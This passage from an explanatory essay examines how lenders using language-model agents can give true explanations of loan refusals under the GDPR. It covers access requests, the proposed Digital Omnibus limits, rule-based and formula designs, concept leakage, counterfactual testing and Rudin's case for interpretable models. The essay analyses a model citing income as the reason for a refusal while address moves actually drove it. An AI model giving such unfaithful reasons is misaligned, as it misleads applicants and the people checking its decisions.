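A data protection authority can demand information, audit the lender, obtain access to its premises and equipment, and order it to answer the applicant's request properly. It can also examine technical details that would be out of place in a letter to the applicant, including the results of rerunning the applicant's file through the model. If the lender can no longer rerun the file because its vendor has withdrawn the model, the lender should probably bear the consequences under the principle of accountability.

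National procedure largely determines what a court can order the lender to produce. The court may appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did for CK, the woman whom a phone operator had refused a contract. Metikoš warns that authorities and courts are already overloaded and that controllers can exploit this to delay. CK's case supports him, since more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, longer than most people can wait for a consumer loan.

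### Showing that a reason is false without the model

The applicant can start by asking for a more precise reason. A lender that says only "Your income is too low" can give the same reason for almost any later refusal. If the lender states that €2,250 would have been enough, the applicant can test that claim by proving an income of €2,280 and applying again.

A second refusal would then be good evidence against the lender's explanation, but not proof, because an agent that samples its output may refuse some applicants who meet the stated condition. The second refusal would be unlucky if the agent refuses 5 in 100 such applicants, and expected if it refuses 88 in 100. The applicant doesn't know the actual rate, but can reasonably ask the lender to explain the contradiction.

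Applicants can run very few such tests. They can apply again after correcting their credit file, but they cannot invent a different address history without committing fraud. Each application also takes time, and credit bureaus may record it.

Another method is to compare cases. Suppose a consumer organisation collects 60 files from people who applied for similar loans on incomes close to €1,900. The lender refused 27 of the 30 applicants who had moved several times recently, and 11 of the other 30. All 38 refusal letters cite income. Since everyone earned about the same, income cannot explain the difference of 53 percentage points, which is far larger than chance would normally produce.

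The lender would object that these people are not typical applicants, because people who got a loan have little reason to send in their files. It might also argue that the frequent movers had larger debts. Both objections are fair, and the organisation would have to check the debts. But the comparison could still persuade an authority to investigate, or a court to order the lender to produce its own figures.

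### Access requests by groups

Gathering such evidence requires many people to request their data, because the right of access covers only a person's own data. Platform workers have done this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

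Access requests can also help in disputes that are not mainly about data protection. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the first Italian case in which a court recognised a platform worker as an employee. The worker had used the right of access to obtain information later used as evidence. This was particularly valuable because the worker had the burden of proof and could not rely on a formal procedure for obtaining documents from the other side.

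Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Member states can choose whether to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* recommends full and mandatory implementation of the article, so that workers' representatives can act more easily. This would help when a person believes a false explanation of a decision and so will not authorise anyone to challenge it.

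### The proposed limits on access requests

A controller can currently refuse or charge for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that the request is. People do not have to give a reason for asking. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted to use them in a claim against the dentist.

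The proposed Digital Omnibus would make it easier to refuse requests. The Commission's version would let controllers refuse or charge for requests from people who exploit their GDPR rights for purposes other than data protection, as the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung explains. Answering requests costs money, and an employer can reasonably complain if a dismissed manager demands ten years of emails mainly to get a better settlement. According to Turki, the Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

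The loan applicant should be fairly safe under the Commission's wording, since contesting an automated decision is a right under the GDPR. Someone claiming unpaid wages or ethnic discrimination is more exposed, because the controller could argue that they only want evidence for a case under another law. If 200 drivers sent identical requests through their union, a company might cite the coordination as proof that this was their purpose. The drivers would then have to argue in court about their motives before they received the data.

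Turki reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. The study concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information their employer already had. The institute represents one side of this debate, but the study uses cases that led to enforcement or successful claims, so the requests in them were not made merely to cause trouble.

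The Council's draft of February 2026 narrowed the proposal so that a controller could refuse a request as abusive only if it could demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi considers this wording more precise but still opposes it, and wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or aims to check whether processing is lawful. Verfassungsblog (2025) doubts that a rule about motives can work, because a controller cannot know a requester's true intention and people could claim to be interested in data protection.

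The Commission also proposed a recital under which people would have to specify what information they want. This would save both sides work when somebody needs only one document. But an applicant who believed the letter about income would probably request the income calculation and bank statements, and not think to ask for the credit file containing somebody else's addresses.

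## Decision procedures whose explanations can be checked

An applicant would have less need to see other people's files if the lender could show how it reached the refusal. The lender in the example could choose a procedure that comes with a true explanation, instead of letting an agent decide and then searching for an explanation. It has at least five options, which differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the language model.

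### The model extracts facts and a written rule decides

The lender can limit the model to reading documents. The model extracts the income, the rent and the number of children, and ordinary code applies a rule the lender wrote. Suppose the rule requires an adult with two children to have €700 a month left after rent and the loan instalment. The applicant has an income of €1,900, rent of €1,100 and an instalment of €320, which leaves €480, so the code refuses the loan.

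The lender can explain this exactly, and can add that an income of €2,120 would have been enough. It doesn't need to run the code repeatedly, because the same figures always give the same result. The three changes of address are not part of the rule.

The figures themselves may be wrong. If the model gets each of five facts right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one file in ten contains at least one error. But applicants know details such as their own rent, so they can spot most of these errors if the letter lists the figures.

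The addresses could still affect the extraction. A model given an address history with three moves might be less likely to count an irregular payment as salary. The lender can prevent this by not giving the credit file to the step that reads the bank statements. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a similar separation in a German central bank system that assesses securities rather than people, where the step that interprets the data receives only the extraction step's output.

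Some rules contain a question that code can't answer, such as whether an income is stable. For questions like this, *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) asks the model only whether the documentation supports each billed item under the applicable rule. Code checks everything else. The software records the grounds for each result and any passages used to reach it. If no rule applies, it reports that it cannot evaluate the item. The record shows where the model's judgment entered the decision, but not why the model answered as it did.

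The lender must also make sure the letter matches the rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that existing systems like it check whether decisions follow rules, but not whether the notices sent to people meet the legal requirements. A lender that applies a perfect rule and then asks a language model to write the letter could still send a false reason, so it should instead fill in a template from the recorded figures.

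The main drawback is the work of writing the rule. The model would still read documents such as blurry photos of pay stubs, and TD's objection that rules couldn't cover its mortgage files was mostly about that task. Deciding in advance how every unusual situation should count is harder, and a strict limit means refusing somebody who has €699 left. Exceptions help, but they make the rule more complicated. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper by the developers of the rule engine it presents, reports that language models make systematic errors on nested exceptions, while the engine followed the written rules consistently. That consistency is expected of ordinary code and doesn't show that the rules were good.

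### The model rates factors and a fixed formula combines them

If the lender can name the relevant factors but can't reduce them to facts, the model can rate each one. Suppose it rates affordability, repayment record and stability from 0 to 10, and the lender's code calculates

$$\text{score}=5\cdot\text{affordability}+3\cdot\text{repayment}+2\cdot\text{stability}$$

and approves scores of 60 or more. The lender runs the applicant's file with and without the address changes:

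| File | Affordability | Repayment | Stability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the address changes | 4 | 9 | 4 | 55 |
| Without the address changes | 5 | 9 | 8 | 68 |

The letter can truthfully state that the score was five points too low and that one more point for affordability would have been enough, but it can't explain why the model rated affordability 4.

In the second row, removing the moves raises the stability rating, as expected, but it also raises the affordability rating, although income and rent are the same. If the lender decides that moves shouldn't count, removes stability from the formula and lowers the pass mark to 48, the moves still decide the case through the affordability rating. The applicant scores 47 with the moves and 52 without them.

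Researchers call this leakage, and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome only from scores for named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, $Y$ the outcome, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's affordability rating leaks if it reveals more about the outcome than true affordability does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the excess into a score. To use such a measure, the lender needs true values for comparison, for example from underwriters who rate a few hundred files without seeing the addresses.

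Accurate ratings can also leak extra information. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage is hard to detect partly because it doesn't directly affect how well the model performs. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes it to using graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Yes-or-no ratings would leave less room for extra information, though a model could still wrongly answer "no" more often for people who move. Much of this research concerns models trained to predict the outcome, and that training rewards leakage. An off-the-shelf model that only rates factors hasn't had that training, but a bad general impression of a file could still lower all its ratings.

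*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this type for several kinds of decision, including loans. A language model determines yes-or-no factors, and a formula with learned weights calculates the probability of approval. In the loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raises that probability from 21.6% to 52.3%. In tests on commonsense and planning questions, an instruction to ignore a factor reduced the factor's influence by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and prompt, while setting its weight to zero removed the influence completely.

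The complete removal follows from how the formula works, so it isn't really an experimental finding. It also applies only to the formula and doesn't show what information the other factors carry. A lender that plans to tell its agent to disregard house moves can learn more from the weak effect of the instruction. Keeping the moves out of the file is much safer than relying on that instruction.

### A separate step decides from the stated reasons

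In this arrangement, one model reads the file and writes reasons, and a second model sees only those reasons and decides. When a single model reasoned before deciding, the probability of refusal depended on both the file $x$ and the reasoning text $c$. Now the second model never sees the file, so the formula becomes

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid c)$$

The stated reasons are sufficient for the result because the second model receives no other information about the applicant. This rules out a refusal that is explained by income but based on an address missing from the stated reasons.

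It doesn't explain why the first model chose those reasons. In the earlier example, the address changes led the model to call the instalment "too heavy" in 55 more runs out of 100. If the second model refuses whenever it reads those words, the address changes still add 55 refusals, and the letter still mentions only the instalment. The first model might also leave out a fact that would have helped, such as a second income.

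The lender can limit this by allowing the first model to report only figures and quotations from the documents, which code can check, and not descriptions such as "heavy". It can also require the model to fill in the same form for every applicant. But with a fixed form, the first model only extracts data, and the lender might then do better to let a written rule decide.

The arrangement needs one extra model call and discards whatever the reasons omit, but the second step takes little compute to test. With six stated reasons, the lender would run the original list and six versions that each leave out a different reason. That makes seven very short texts to run instead of seven versions of a whole loan file. The lender would still have to test the first step on whole files.

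### The model decides and the lender tests the explanation

The lender can keep its agent and test explanations by changing the applicant's file and rerunning the agent. It should do this before using the agent as well as when an applicant asks. Running a few hundred files with and without particular facts would show that recent moves often lead to refusal. The lender could then decide whether it can defend this, and stop retrieving address histories if it can't.

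When a lender tests an explanation by changing the applicant's own file, the explanation is true for those changes, within sampling error. The lender still doesn't know which untested factors influenced the decision or how the model computed it.

Testing ten facts with 100 runs each, plus 100 runs of the original file, takes 1,100 runs, or 4,400 model calls, because the invented agent makes four calls per run. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 calls to calculate attribution scores for 21 facts about one borrower. Their models estimated the probability of repayment directly, so the researchers didn't have to count refusals. Either number of calls seems affordable for a disputed €10,000 loan, but expensive for every application.

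### What to store, and what to do when a provider retires the model

The lender can only rerun a decision if it has kept everything that went into it. For each application, it should store:

- the exact version of the model, since a provider may change what a general product name refers to
- the full instructions and the version of the surrounding software
- the documents and tool results as the model received them, in the same order
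- the settings, such as the temperature and any random seed
- everything the model wrote, including its reasoning if the provider supplies it
- the tests of the explanation and their results

A link to the credit bureau wouldn't be enough, because the bureau may have corrected the file since. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. Such an entry would matter if the lender split its work among four agents and one of them closed the file.

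This archive contains bank statements and other sensitive data, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The lender can't justify keeping everything forever on the grounds that somebody might ask about a decision. It should restrict access to the records, set a retention period based on how long people can realistically contest a decision, and delete the records when that period ends.

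Even a complete archive is much less useful if the provider retires the model. The lender can still prove what the model received and wrote, but it can no longer test what the model would have done without the address changes, and running the file on the successor would show only how the successor behaves.

The lender could negotiate access to the old version for as long as people can contest decisions, or use an open-weight model and store the parameters. Otherwise it has to run the tests while the model is still available. Suppose the provider announces a retirement and the lender has 2,000 refusals on file. Testing five facts per refusal with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs of the original, would take 240,000 model calls. If changing a fact reduced the refusal rate from 90% to 35%, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The lender would usually detect an effect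 of 55 points but could easily miss one of 10.

If it is too late even for that, the lender can offer the applicant a new decision by another procedure. The applicant may want this most, but it doesn't explain the old refusal, and the lender should admit that it can't explain that refusal.

### A person decides

A model can sort the documents for an underwriter, who then reads them and decides for her own reasons. If her involvement is real, the decision falls outside Article 22, though other laws may require an explanation. Colleagues can hold her to the reasons she gives, but these may be rationalisations, or may reflect the model's output if she read it first.

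The main drawback is the time this takes. At 40 minutes a file, 2,000 refusals take more than 1,300 hours. A lender could reduce this by letting software approve clear cases and sending all the others to underwriters. The approvals would still be automated decisions, but people who got their loan have little reason to contest them.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should mostly avoid decisions that need a separate explanation. She favours models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few whole-number points. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

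She argues against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. The argument is convincing against a simple model meant to reproduce all of an agent's decisions. It applies much less to a tested statement about one applicant's file, which isn't offered as a replacement for the agent.

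Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She writes that there is often no significant difference on structured data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary American system that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Using more factors also leads to more typing errors. If each of 130 factors has an independent 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

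Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's claim about accuracy needs some qualification for credit. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared two models that predict loan defaults. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can inspect, scored 0.27 on a measure of how well a model picks out defaulters, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.38. Logistic regression is only one interpretable model, and Rudin expects analysts to improve the features after seeing the first results. Still, a bank with these figures would have a reason to prefer XGBoost.

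That isn't a reason to prefer a language model. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 credit card clients, giving it 12 labelled examples, while the conventional models learned from 24,000. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 propose and answer ten yes-or-no questions about each credit report, such as whether revolving debt exceeded a threshold. Logistic regression then made the decision from the answers. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked a GPT model to imagine being the borrower and predict repayment. The table compares these results with those of AlMarri et al. and He et al. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is chance.

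| Study | Measure | Language model alone | Inspectable formula | Many decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and Prahallad | AUC | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| AlMarri and colleagues | AUC | 0.67 | – | 0.73 |
| *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* | AUC | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| Butler and colleagues | Accuracy | 50.7% | 69.0% | – |
| He and colleagues | Accuracy | 68.2% | 68.9% | – |

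The language model didn't do better in any of these comparisons. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the original German dataset were good risks. If He and colleagues kept that proportion, approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. In Butler and colleagues' test, the language model classified between 77% and 85% of applicants as risky, although only half were.

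Claude Sonnet 5 caught 47% of defaulters, more than the other models; random forest, the best-known tree method, caught 37%. But it also flagged more people who went on to pay. Datta and Prahallad's figures imply about 190 such clients for the language model, 80 for the random forest and 45 for logistic regression. A lender that refused credit based on these flags would owe explanations to many more people it had wrongly turned away.

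These comparisons favour conventional models in two ways. The language models had few or no examples to learn from, and all the data came from tables, where conventional models do best. Datta and Prahallad acknowledge that a language model might contribute something new if it could also read unstructured text, which they didn't test. In Butler and colleagues' experiment with news articles, the model alone classified 89.7% correctly, compared with 81.3% for the ten questions and the formula.

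The loss from using an inspectable procedure on text isn't always so large. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) tested a system that scores school pupils' written answers using features a language model extracts. Its agreement with human markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was within 0.06 on average of that of the best black-box models. A loan file combines tables and text, so it would make sense for a lender to compare its agent with a formula that uses facts the same model extracted from the same files. None of these credit studies makes that comparison using bank statements.

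Butler and colleagues warn that extraction errors can corrupt an otherwise transparent formula, so the lender should measure them separately. An interpretable model can also be unlawful. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, by Asghari, Birner and colleagues, describes a 2018 Finnish case in which a company refused a man credit on the basis of statistical probabilities. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a city or spoken Swedish as his first language. A points table could have contained exactly those criteria, although publishing it would probably have led someone to object sooner.

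### Whether a language model may decide alone

One side in the legal dispute concludes that a controller may not let a language model decide alone if the controller can't give a faithful explanation. This conclusion needs four premises. The GDPR must require a true account of how the person's data affected the result. Technical difficulty must not excuse the controller from giving that account. The available explanations of the model must fall short of what the law requires. Finally, failing to explain must make the decision itself unlawful, not only the controller's answer to the access request.

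*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives considerable support to the first two premises, as the section on the GDPR explained. The fourth is less obvious, because a lender could answer one request badly without having to stop using its system. The best argument for it is based on Article 22(3), which requires a lender that relies on contract or consent to provide safeguards, including the right to contest a decision. The Court linked contesting a decision to understanding the reasons for it, so arguably a lender that knows it can't explain its refusals lacks the required safeguards and can't rely on either exception.

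Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, takes another route, through Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. On this view, a controller has to plan for explanations when it chooses the system, before anyone asks for one. The duty also depends on cost and the state of the art. This brings Loredan's argument close to Rudin's proposal, since an opaque agent is hard to defend if an equally accurate procedure that people can inspect costs about the same.

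The other side concludes that tested explanations are enough if the controller is open about their limits. This holds only if the law accepts a true but incomplete account of how the data affected the result, and if the tests are good enough to support that account. Asghari and colleagues, writing before the judgment, support the first condition. They think an explanation has to enable the person to appeal, but doesn't necessarily have to disclose everything about how the system works. In the Finnish case, three statements about what would have changed the result were enough to expose the discrimination without anyone tracing a computation. But the company at first denied that it owed any reasons, and the facts emerged only after further investigation.

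Authorities have not settled the dispute. The 2018 guidelines don't prohibit any type of model. The Austrian authority expects information about the individual case, which a tested explanation can provide. Loredan reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor has called AI systems that obscure the logic behind decisions "unacceptable", but the word comes from a 2023 technology briefing, which doesn't bind lenders. The French constitutional ruling is stricter, but it covers only public bodies.

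The two conclusions are largely compatible. The first prohibits solely automated decisions only when the controller can't explain them faithfully, and the second describes how some controllers can. They conflict over whether running the model repeatedly on altered files counts as a faithful explanation. Under the middle reading of the judgment, good tests of this kind should usually qualify. A lender that only passes on the explanation its model wrote would fail under either conclusion.

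Tests will sometimes fail to show why an application was refused. Suppose the lender changes ten facts in another applicant's file, separately and in likely combinations, and the refusal rate never falls by more than 5 percentage points. To be honest, the lender would have to write to the applicant that it doesn't know why its agent refused the loan. Asghari and colleagues think giving no explanation can be better than giving a misleading one, so the lender shouldn't send the model's own reason instead. But admitting that it doesn't know wouldn't meet the Court's requirement to explain the result, so the lender should withdraw the refusal and have an underwriter decide.
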